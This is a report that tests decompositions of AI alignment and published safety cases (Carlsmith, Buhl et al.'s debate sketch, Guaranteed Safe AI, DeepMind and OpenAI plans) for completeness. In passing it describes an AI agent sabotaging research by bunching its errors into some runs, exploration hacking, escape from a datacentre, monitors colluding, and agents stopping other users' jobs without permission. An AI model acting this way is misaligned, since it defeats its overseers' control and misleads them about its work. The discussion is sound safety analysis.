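Outer alignment, inner alignment and the other subproblems all concern one AI system and the people it serves. Solving them for every system would, at best, give us a world in which each system does what its user wants. That wouldn't guarantee that AI never causes a catastrophe, which is the larger goal of many researchers.

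### A standard in between

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, proposes a standard that lies between the two. The essay opens a series that, by December 2025, had almost entirely replaced an earlier one. The standard has two main goals:

- *Safety*: people avoid a "loss of control", in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. An AI is rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown.
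- *Benefits*: some people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task.

Solving the alignment problem means achieving both goals while also building superintelligent agents and becoming able to use their main abilities safely. Safety alone would be too low a standard, because people could meet it by never building such agents. Carlsmith calls that *avoiding* the problem and thinks it should remain an option.

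This standard doesn't require the AI to have exactly the right values. Carlsmith expects that limits on what an AI can do, and rules such as not lying, will help keep an imperfect AI safe.

Some terrible outcomes are also compatible with the standard. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, Carlsmith doesn't count it as rogue, because its designers intended this. The same goes for an AI general that invades another country on a dictator's orders. A developer could also solve the problem after someone else's rogue AI is already loose. Carlsmith acknowledges these limits, calling a solution in his sense "very much not enough" to prevent a loss of control later.

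A later essay in the series splits the task of giving AIs safe motivations into four steps. In Carlsmith's summary, the first three aim to ensure that an AI follows instructions, without faking it, even when it has a real chance to go rogue. The fourth is to ensure that the instructions themselves rule out going rogue. In requirements engineering terms, this fourth step is a separate leaf goal for whoever writes the instructions, and an AI that follows instructions perfectly can't make up for instructions that don't meet it.

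### Four routes to a catastrophe

Suppose the top goal is that AI systems never cause a catastrophe, and the subgoal is that every AI system does what its user wants. We can find what the subgoal leaves open by negating the top goal and looking for obstacles. This derivation is original. Well-meaning systems can make mistakes, but we assume that these don't.

Now suppose that the subgoal holds and the top goal fails. AI systems have caused a catastrophe, although each did what its user wanted. Three questions divide up the possibilities:

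1. Did any user want the catastrophe? If so, the obstacle is a user with harmful aims.
2. If nobody wanted it, was one system enough to cause it? If so, its user asked for something without realising where it would lead.
3. If it took several systems, were they working against each other? If so, the obstacle is conflict. If not, it is harm from their interaction.

Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so these four obstacles are exhaustive and don't overlap. This assumes that every system has exactly one user, which is false for a system that takes orders from a whole company.

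The first obstacle depends on which definition of intent alignment we use. A system that faithfully helps a cult build a weapon is intent aligned by Christiano's definition. Hubinger's definition excludes it because the optimal policy for the system's objective would be catastrophic for people in general.

The second obstacle depends on what "wants" means. Suppose a government asks its AI to eradicate a pest, and the AI uses a method that also kills the insects that pollinate the country's crops. The government wanted the pest gone but didn't want a famine. If "what the user wants" means what the user asked for, the AI did what its user wanted. If it means what the user would want after hearing about the pollinators, the AI didn't do what its user wanted, so the case is a failure of intent alignment and not a problem that remains once intent alignment is achieved.

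### Whose values?

The blog post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* distinguishes intent alignment, in which an AI behaves as its user intends, from a more ambitious target, usually called *value alignment*, in which it acts in accordance with its user's values. Intent alignment is enough for a translation app, but an agent that acts on its own initiative may need value alignment. According to the post, it is an open question how close to perfect the values would have to be before people could safely hand over control.

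Value alignment would deal with more of the obstacles, but how many depends on whose values the systems are aligned with. The entries in this table are original and assume that the systems are competent enough to foresee the consequences of their actions.

| Obstacle | Each system acts on its own user's values | All systems act on the same good values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user with harmful aims | Remains, if the user's values are harmful | Removed |
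| A user who doesn't realise what a request will lead to | Removed | Removed |
| Conflict between systems | Remains, if users' values differ | Mostly removed, though systems may still disagree about facts |
| Harm from interaction | Remains | Remains, if the systems can't coordinate |

The last column also requires somebody to decide which values are good. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns that competitive pressure may determine this instead, leaving AIs aligned with companies that care about profit or with people planning a coup.

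Requirements engineers face a similar problem when they decide whose goals to include in a model. In _Towards use of i* to addressing AI Alignment_, Daniel Gross argues that alignment also involves the interests of everyone who builds, uses or is affected by AI, and that powerful parties can keep some of those interests out of the discussion. He proposes mapping these interests with i*, a modelling method that records what each party wants and whom it depends on to get it.

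The example comes from Bent Flyvbjerg's study of a Danish town. The mayor and his planners argued for putting a bus terminal next to the transport system so that travellers could change more quickly. But they had planned the transport system to justify that location. The debate stayed on transfer times, and the town ended up with more accidents, noise and pollution.

The mayor had in effect presented a choice as a domain property. Given the transport system, the terminal's location followed from the goal of quick transfers, so a completeness check would have found nothing wrong. An AI company could do the same by treating it as a fact of nature that its competitors will build dangerous systems anyway. An i* modeller would ask why the transport system was there and who had chosen it. Gross does not test the method on an AI system, and concedes that a modelling technique may make no difference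 when powerful people hide what they know.

### Conflict that nobody wants

AI systems with different users may fight even if no user wants them to. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni call a conflict *unendorsed* if it results from decisions that none of the humans in charge would endorse after proper reflection. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In the last part of their series, *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), they ask whether intent alignment would prevent such conflicts.

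They start from Hubinger's split of impact alignment into intent alignment and capability robustness, and ask which capabilities an intent-aligned AI needs to avoid unendorsed conflict. In their analysis, such a conflict can happen only if two conditions both hold:

1. The AIs lack some ability they need for cooperation, or misunderstand what their overseers want in situations that call for it.
2. Consulting the overseers doesn't prevent the conflict.

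The abilities in the first condition include making believable promises and proving private information. Two AIs may both prefer a treaty to a war, but if neither can prove how strong its side is, each may think the other is bluffing. An AI may also misjudge how bad its overseer would consider a war, or how the overseer would want to reason about a difficult negotiation.

The second condition could still be met even though an AI that is trying to do what people want should ask before it starts a war. Clifton and colleagues describe three ways this safeguard could fail. The AIs' design may already have locked them into a way of bargaining that can't solve these problems. The AIs may have unintentionally corrupted their overseers' preferences. Or an earlier catastrophe may have left the overseers unable to intervene.

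Unendorsed conflict needs both conditions, so preventing either one is enough. Negating their analysis therefore gives an OR-refinement in which either the AIs can cooperate and understand the relevant preferences, or consultation always works. Having both would provide a backup, but the two could fail together, because an AI that doesn't realise how much its overseer dreads a war may also see no reason to ask about it.

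The first alternative is also hard to assign to one system. Suppose two fishing companies each have an AI that decides how much to catch, and neither AI can make a binding promise. The table gives each company's profit.

| | B holds back | B fishes hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A fishes hard | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A earns more by fishing hard whatever B does (8 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 1), and the same is true for B. So both fish hard, and each company gets 2 instead of the 6 it would have got if both had held back. Each AI does as well as it can for its user given what the other does, so by most standards it is both intent aligned and capability robust.

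A binding agreement to hold back would solve the problem, and Clifton and colleagues count the ability to make one as a capability. But A's promise is no use unless B can verify it and make one in return, so neither developer can supply this capability alone.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* goes further, concluding that solving intent alignment would neither make AGI beneficial enough to humans nor greatly reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. It argues that people's intentions conflict, so AIs aligned with different people will have conflicting intentions too, and will act on them too fast for any existing human process to resolve the conflicts. It also argues that no AI can act as the judge, because it wouldn't have everyone's consent.

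The first step is hard to dispute, but the others are easier to question. An intent-aligned AI will slow down and negotiate if its user wants it to, although it may then lose to a faster rival. People could also agree on an AI mediator in advance, as companies already agree on human arbitrators.

Clifton and colleagues make the weaker claim that intent alignment might not be sufficient. They take seriously the objection that people could leave this research to aligned AI assistants, which would do it faster. They reply that the assistants may arrive too late for some decisions, and that people should concentrate on those now.

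They also doubt that intent alignment is *necessary* for reducing conflict. Suppose developers train several AIs together and repeatedly keep whichever gets the highest reward. An AI can then succeed by lowering the others' rewards, so training may instil spite. Developers can remove this pressure by not making the AIs compete, even if they can't control what other goals the AIs learn. This works only if they do it before an AI starts behaving well merely to get through training.

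### Harm without conflict

AI systems can also do badly together when they aren't working against each other. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a group of identical agents had nine jobs left to place. One option had room for six jobs and the other for two. When the agents shared a record of an earlier success, they all chose the first option in all 24 trials. They completed six jobs, but could have completed eight by splitting up.

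Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this, because the first option is sensible for an agent on its own. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) recommends testing whole populations for the same reason. In that study, agents given the same warning kept responding to it in the same way, which left the group worse off. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did.

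In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that work for one user and share a goal. In their main experiment, a project manager divided a programming task among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. They compared the team with a single agent doing the whole task, and repeated the comparison for five Claude models, with about 30 runs per setup.

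One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. Within the budget, it could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases.

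Teams chose less safety than single agents did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable of the five models, than for a single one. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict how safe a team of its copies would be on another.

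Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Controlling for these three behaviours in a regression cut the difference by 84%, to about 4 points.

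KAOS, a requirements engineering method, assigns each leaf goal to one agent that can monitor and control it. The manager gave each coder one module, so nobody was responsible for whether the finished program caught enough patients. The manager's split is an incomplete refinement because the program could still be unsafe even if every coder completed its module.

The remedies fit this rule fairly well, although Srinivasan and colleagues don't discuss KAOS:

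- One coder became the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file. This raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, though the effect was uneven for two of the models.
- The manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. Together with the safety lead, this raised the share by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.
- Every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. This didn't reliably close the gap.
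- Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do. This didn't reliably close the gap either. The manager could read the files but had no tools for editing them, and depended on the coders to notice problems.

Group chats and having agents review each other's work were also unreliable.

The 84% figure should be treated with some caution. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how many patients the program had missed, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Attempts to fix the program are also closely tied to its final safety, so it isn't surprising that they explain much of the difference. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The success of the safety lead is better evidence, because the experimenters assigned that role.

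### One agent each, or one for everybody?

In that experiment, all the agents on the team worked for the same user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and compared these teams with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served all the users. They used 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models from three companies. In every scenario, the users wanted different things from a resource that couldn't satisfy them all. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the environments when the agents could message each other.

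| What the users share | Measure of success | Coordinator | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computing budget | Value of the finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| The calendar of a fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

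In the fourth environment, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons differed between environments. In the computing-budget environment, many agents in large teams never did anything. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on some other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so actions that helped the group could harm an individual user.

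For the group meals and trips, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late. When the agent confirmed the order, the request was in its context in only 47% to 67% of cases.

The remedies also differed. A leader that ranked jobs by value helped with the computing budget, and teams of four or eight users then did better than the coordinator. For meals and trips, letting only a leader confirm the order made almost no difference, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. With that block, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of repeats of runs that had failed, compared with 46% when nothing was changed.

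These studies partly support Großmann's claim that individually aligned systems can form harmful collectives, but neither tests it cleanly. An agent that never starts its user's jobs isn't doing what its user wants, so the subgoal fails along with the top goal. The coordinator could also see every user's request, which the separate agents could not, so some of its advantage may come from better information. None of the harms was catastrophic, and the sepsis patients were records in a dataset.

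### Was alignment ever meant to cover this?

A natural reply is that these are real problems but not alignment problems. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* defends its narrow definition in roughly this way. Christiano writes that a broader definition would include many subproblems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need totally different techniques.

In his 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano presents intent alignment as one part of "making AI go well", within a larger tree that also includes the other problems. According to a reader's summary of the talk, the top level of the tree consists of alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. Conflict between well-behaved systems could go under the third heading.

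The reply is sound if the narrower top goal is stated. Someone who claims only that solving a set of subproblems would make each system do what its user wants can accept all four obstacles, because none is a counterexample to that claim. The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith's standard, since he explicitly excludes misuse from his version of safety.

But someone who argues that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe can't use this reply, because they have claimed the larger goal. The doomsday cult is a counterexample to that claim if "alignment" means that a system does what its user wants. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* criticizes researchers for often treating "solve alignment" as the same thing as making sure that AI doesn't kill everyone.

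The top goal in Hubinger's diagram, impact alignment, excludes helping the cult, but it still concerns one agent at a time. If thousands of fishing AIs each catch a little too much, the fish may die out even though no single catch was a catastrophe. The larger goal can therefore fail even if every agent is impact aligned.

To reach that goal, the tree needs further subgoals. For example, people with catastrophic aims must be unable to get hold of a capable system, and systems with different users must have a way to make binding agreements. Most of these subgoals depend on governments, companies and users doing things that no AI developer can enforce alone. Some may have nobody to carry them out. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise on their own don't always have a team lead available, as when strangers' agents meet in the same booking system.

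## What do published safety arguments assume when they split safety into claims?

Without solving alignment in general, a developer can argue that one AI system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. A structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, is called a *safety case*. Engineers write safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases, or similar documents, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.

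Buhl and colleagues use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence to split a top claim into subclaims until each one rests on evidence. The result looks a lot like a goal tree. The comparison below is original to this report, as are the checks in the rest of this section unless credited otherwise.

| Safety case | Goal tree |
| --- | --- |
| A claim, such as "the agent is mostly honest" | A goal |
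| A split of one claim into several | An AND-refinement |
| A *side-claim* that the subclaims are adequate for the claim | The claim that the refinement is complete |
| Evidence at the bottom of the tree | An agent responsible for each leaf goal |
| A *defeater* | Roughly, an obstacle |

An author may leave out the side-claim only if the subclaims logically imply the claim. (Buhl and colleagues are a little lenient here. They also leave it out where the subclaims don't strictly imply the claim but could be reworded so that they did.)

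A defeater is a possible fact that would invalidate the evidence for a claim or make it insufficient. Suppose the claim is that human judges can tell which side of a debate is right, and the evidence is that they do well on mathematics, where someone can check the answers. One defeater is that this skill doesn't carry over to questions nobody can check. If so, the judges might still be good at those questions, but the developers have lost their reason for thinking so. An obstacle is stronger because it makes the goal itself fail.

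### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent to do AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on a question that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research by faking its results in a way nobody at the company could detect.

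To prevent this, the developers train the agent through debate. One copy, the "prover", breaks an argument for its answer into subclaims, and another, the "estimator", gives each subclaim a probability. The debate follows a single line of argument down to a question simple enough for a simulated human judge, and the result determines the reward. The developers hope this makes honesty the best way to win.

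The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by switching to a different policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate doesn't drift above a somewhat larger fraction, ε, because the developers keep training it.
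4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

### Do the four claims entail safety?

On the natural reading, the four claims are together sufficient for safety. The first two imply that the error rate is at most ε′ when training ends, the third is that it stays below ε from then on, and the fourth is that an error rate below ε is low enough. None is redundant if claim 3 is only about drift from that starting point. If claim 3 meant that the error rate stays below ε whatever it was at the start, claims 3 and 4 would be sufficient by themselves and the argument wouldn't need the debate game.

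But the entailment depends on what an error rate is. Buhl and colleagues support claim 4 by arguing that sabotaging a paper takes at least Z bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one run. They suggest calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate.

Claim 4 needs the error limit to hold within every run, and an average over many runs doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1%, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions per run is 10. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is only about 0.3%. But an agent that wants to sabotage research won't spread its errors out. It could behave perfectly in one run and take 20 bad actions in the next, which would sabotage half of its papers with an average error rate of exactly 1%.

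Buhl and colleagues discuss a related defeater, that separate runs might coordinate, which is why the developers reset the datacentre. The agent in this example can misbehave without coordinating, as long as it can use some feature of the question to decide when.

The four claims also cover only the agent. The company in the example uses a second copy of the system, an "oracle" that answers developers' questions but can't run code. A full safety case needs a similar argument for the oracle, and another showing that the two together are no more dangerous than they are separately.

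### What the debate case leaves to other people and to future research

Several of the leaf claims are expectations in the KAOS sense. Developers have to retrain the agent on schedule, reset the datacentre after each run and keep the questions within AI research. Human judges have to be free of large systematic errors. The software can't enforce any of this, and Buhl and colleagues suggest having outsiders regularly verify that the company is following its own procedure.

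Other leaf claims need research that nobody had done when the sketch came out.

| Claim | What it relies on | State of the evidence in May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Equilibrium | The agent doesn't avoid strategies that training would reward ("exploration hacking") | No known way to guarantee it |
| 2. Few errors at equilibrium | A debater can't win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find | A new debate protocol should prevent this, but the safety case still needs a proof |
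| 2. Few errors at equilibrium | Small changes in the debaters' probabilities don't change the verdict | None yet |
| 3. No drift | Retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy | Straightforward, but only where a few errors do little damage |
| 4. Errors are tolerable | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Threat modelling, for one of three threats |

Buhl and colleagues state most of these gaps and conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They also say claims 3 and 4 fail in high-stakes settings, where a single error could be disastrous. The sketch therefore doesn't work for the most dangerous systems unless someone extends it.

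The sketch also has to deal with dangers nobody has thought of, and it does this partly through side-claims. One is that only three threats are relevant: false papers, malicious code hidden in the output, and escape from the datacentre. The reasoning is that the agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the datacentre or by leaving it. That is a sensible way to make a list exhaustive, but narrowing "papers" to "false papers" leaves out accurate ones, such as a paper that correctly explains how to build a much more dangerous system. Such a paper could contain no malicious code and not help the agent escape, so the list is incomplete if that paper counts as an unacceptable outcome.

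The other side-claim concerns an imaginary process that would examine every possible argument and counterargument. An actual debate only approximates this process. Buhl and colleagues identify three reasons why the process's verdicts might be wrong, then claim there are no others. Their evidence would be that enough people had looked for more and found none. This makes the completeness claim explicit, unlike in the diagrams of outer and inner alignment, but a failed search can't establish that a list is domain-complete.

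A different part of the sketch handles surprises better. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error the judges miss is as harmful as possible, rather than trying to predict which errors those will be. They argue that even then, the agent couldn't do enough damage in a few steps. This covers motives and tricks nobody has imagined, as long as the harm needs many bad actions and goes through a channel on the list.

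### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want more than a bound on errors. (Dalrymple, also known as davidad, proposed splitting alignment into reward specification and adequate policy learning.) In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they argue that testing can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

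Their alternative has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the safety specification according to the world model.

In the notation D, S ⊨ R, D is the world model and S is the behaviour of the AI system. Despite its name, the safety specification is R rather than S, because it describes what people want to be true in the world. The verifier checks whether D and S together entail R. This is the only approach in this section in which a program, rather than a reader, could confirm that the parts are sufficient.

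The verifier can't confirm D, however. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition includes the further condition that the world model should cover *all* potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. The completeness of the approach depends on this condition. If the model leaves out a way for the system to do harm, the proof is still valid and the harm can still happen, as with the plane that aquaplaned in Warsaw. As an example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

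Whether R is adequate is a separate question. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is vague, with disputed edge cases, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a system optimises for it.

Their main protection against the unexpected is a deliberately cautious world model. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 6 metres from the path of a self-driving car. Nobody can predict exactly what the pedestrian will do, so the model allows movement in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and the verifier has to show that the car is safe in every case. At that speed the pedestrian needs at least two seconds to reach the car's path, so a car that can always stop in that time passes. The developers don't need to understand how pedestrians behave, but they do need the assumed maximum speed to be right. Someone on roller skates moving at 6 metres per second would reach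 the path in one second, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup ready to take over. A monitor could detect the skater's speed if someone had thought to measure it, but the backup might still not be able to stop the car in one second.

A guarantee at the far end of their scale uses no world model and holds in every possible world. D is then empty, so it can't be wrong. But without a world model, a verifier can normally check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and whether an output is harmful usually depends on the world.

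### Does the world model only move the problem?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work directly on threat modelling, asking what people are worried about and why.

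Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a more general case against relying on proofs. Proofs work on systems with fully specified rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Even with one, getting accurate enough models and data about particular situations would be very hard. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's authors, singles out these two critiques as the most substantive.

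*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* already contains three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model.

The first is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works for doubts the modellers can quantify, but not for a danger missing from every version of the model they consider.

The second is that an AI system can be a serious threat only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which it could do only if sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't seem to establish that a safety guarantee is possible. An AI system's plan needs an accurate prediction of one course of events, but a safety guarantee needs a model that covers every harmful one. An AI system could also cause a disaster through a plan that goes wrong.

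The third reply is the most convincing. Every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, rely on a datacentre being isolated. Threat modelling also relies on a picture of the world, though usually a less precise one. Outsiders can inspect and challenge an explicit model, as regulators do in other industries. But this is a reason to write assumptions down, and Hatfield-Dodds could accept it and still doubt that a proof based on those assumptions is worth the effort.

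The disagreement is narrower for modest applications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with applications such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The world model for such a machine could be small, because R is small, but the guarantee covers only the pathogens on the list.

### Google DeepMind's plan

The 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind is much broader in scope than either of these but makes much weaker claims. It concerns harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity. Shah and colleagues don't present their four risk areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) as exhaustive, so a gap in the list doesn't refute them, but finding the gaps is still useful.

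One published argument divides AI risk into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intent. If a developer deliberately builds an AI system to seize control of a country, that is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't a mistake, because the system knows what it is doing. It isn't a structural risk either, because those are harms that no one person could have prevented by acting differently, and here the developer could have. Harm that the developer intends therefore falls outside all four areas.

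A slow accident falls outside them too. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a *short* sequence of outputs that directly causes harm the system didn't foresee. Suppose one AI system manages a country's irrigation and, without realising it, takes slightly too much groundwater every day for twenty years, until the wells run dry. Nobody misused the system, it didn't knowingly do harm, and fixing that one system would have prevented the problem.

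The plan addresses only two of the four areas, misuse and misalignment, in any depth. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, and mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones much less likely than misuse or misalignment. They also set aside governance, systems whose goals drift over time, and new dangers from superintelligence. The most capable system they plan for matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

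They state their assumptions about how AI will develop:

- AI systems won't stop at human level, so people will need AI help to supervise them.
- Powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so safety measures have to work with current training methods.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would leave little time to react to problems.
- Progress is approximately continuous. General capabilities don't jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

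The last assumption, that capabilities grow in small steps, deals with unknown risks. If it holds, developers can test their methods at each step and find out which of their beliefs were wrong before the consequences become severe. Shah and colleagues admit that a single leap from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work would very likely bring some major problem they hadn't foreseen.

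Behaviour may change abruptly even if capabilities grow smoothly, so continuity helps only if a problem first appears in a mild form. The diamond-making agent in the discussion of Turner's argument switches from digging to faking as soon as it can think of the video, and tests of a slightly weaker agent would have shown nothing wrong.

The assumption also concerns progress relative to inputs, not calendar time. If AI speeds up research enough, developers could pass through many small steps in a month. In that case, Shah and colleagues expect to need AI systems for some of the safety work, so their ability to react would depend partly on the technology they were trying to check.

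The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers try to train an aligned model, and they also restrict and monitor it so that it can't do severe harm even if the training fails. In a goal tree, this is an OR-refinement, since either line would be enough if it worked perfectly. Shah and colleagues expect the first to have flaws, so they want both.

They outline four kinds of safety case to go with this, which are also alternatives:

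- *Inability*: the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.
- *Supervision*: people or other AI systems would notice a harmful output and stop it in time.
- *Incentives*: training rewarded the intended goal, so the system pursues it.
- *Understanding*: developers know how the model works well enough to certify that its outputs are safe.

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought an inability case suited the models of the time but might soon stop applying, and that a case based on understanding was a long way off. A supervision case fails if the AI monitors collude with the system they are watching. The debate sketch is mainly an incentives case. Shah and colleagues highlight that, for incentives cases, nobody knows how to show that training has covered enough of the situations the system may meet. The maze agent illustrates this problem.

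### OpenAI's safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how alignment researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case. They have tended to write safety cases to justify a system once it exists, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The difference affects unknown risks in particular, because engineers who look for hazards during development can still change the design, while someone who writes the case afterwards has a reason to stop looking.

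OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

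OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for the whole life of a model, from training to release. The emphasis is different at each stage:

- During research, developers contain the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.
- During internal use, they test its alignment and monitor it closely.
- After release, they protect against both misuse and misalignment at scale.

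This structure resembles decomposition by cases, which requires the cases to cover every possibility. A model copy that has escaped its sandbox or been stolen is not in research, internal use or release in the intended sense. The safeguards for all three stages could work as designed while that copy did harm elsewhere. To complete the argument, OpenAI has to show that no copy can leave the three stages, or add a fourth case for copies that do.

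OpenAI has published guidelines and procedures, but these aren't enough to test whether a set of subclaims entails a top claim. A reader would need the claims from an actual safety case and the reasons for thinking that nothing is missing. Outside experts may get closer to checking one. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on publication and resolving disputes. These assessors can check whether a safety case's premises are true, which is at least as important as whether the premises entail its conclusion.

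Some of these safeguards could also help with risks that nobody has predicted. A sandbox, for example, can limit the damage whatever the cause. OpenAI's plan also covers responding to incidents and disclosing them, but a response can't start until a model's harmful behavior is detected.

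## How can competing decompositions be compared?

A good decomposition has to make the problem easier as well as be complete. Completeness alone isn't enough to choose between decompositions, because every goal has a complete decomposition whose only subgoal is the goal itself. For example, "the system never does anything catastrophic" follows from itself, but this gives researchers nothing to work on.

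The five criteria below build on the requirements engineers' tests. The comparison itself is original.

### Five criteria

The first criterion is whether the entailment holds and, if it doesn't, how badly it fails. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, calls a refinement *partial* if

0 < P(G | SG1, ..., SGn, Dom) < 1

The vertical bar means "given", so the goal is possible but not certain when all the subgoals hold. A partial refinement with a probability of 0.99 is far better than one with a probability of 0.1. Van Lamsweerde's laxer probabilistic test counts a refinement as complete if this probability is above zero, so almost any list of sensible safety measures would pass.

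Decompositions can also be compared by how well the evidence supports their assumptions about the world. Counting the assumptions doesn't help much, since three can be joined into one with "and". An engineer can inspect a railway to find out whether its trains can reverse, but nobody knows how to check that training will produce the right policy rather than another that fits the data. It helps to write the assumptions next to the requirements, as *A lightweight technique for assessing risks in requirements analysis* does in its goal graphs.

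We should also compare the strength of the leaf goals with that of the top goal. If the leaves and the domain properties together entail the top goal, they must be at least as strong as it, but each leaf can be much weaker on its own. For example, allocating an ambulance is far easier than getting one to the scene in time. A decomposition loses this advantage if one leaf contains nearly the whole problem, as capability robustness does once someone redefines it to exclude catastrophic mistakes. The leaves can also require more than the top goal does. Christiano's two-step plan would reject a digital copy of an ethical person, even if the copy would never cause a catastrophe.

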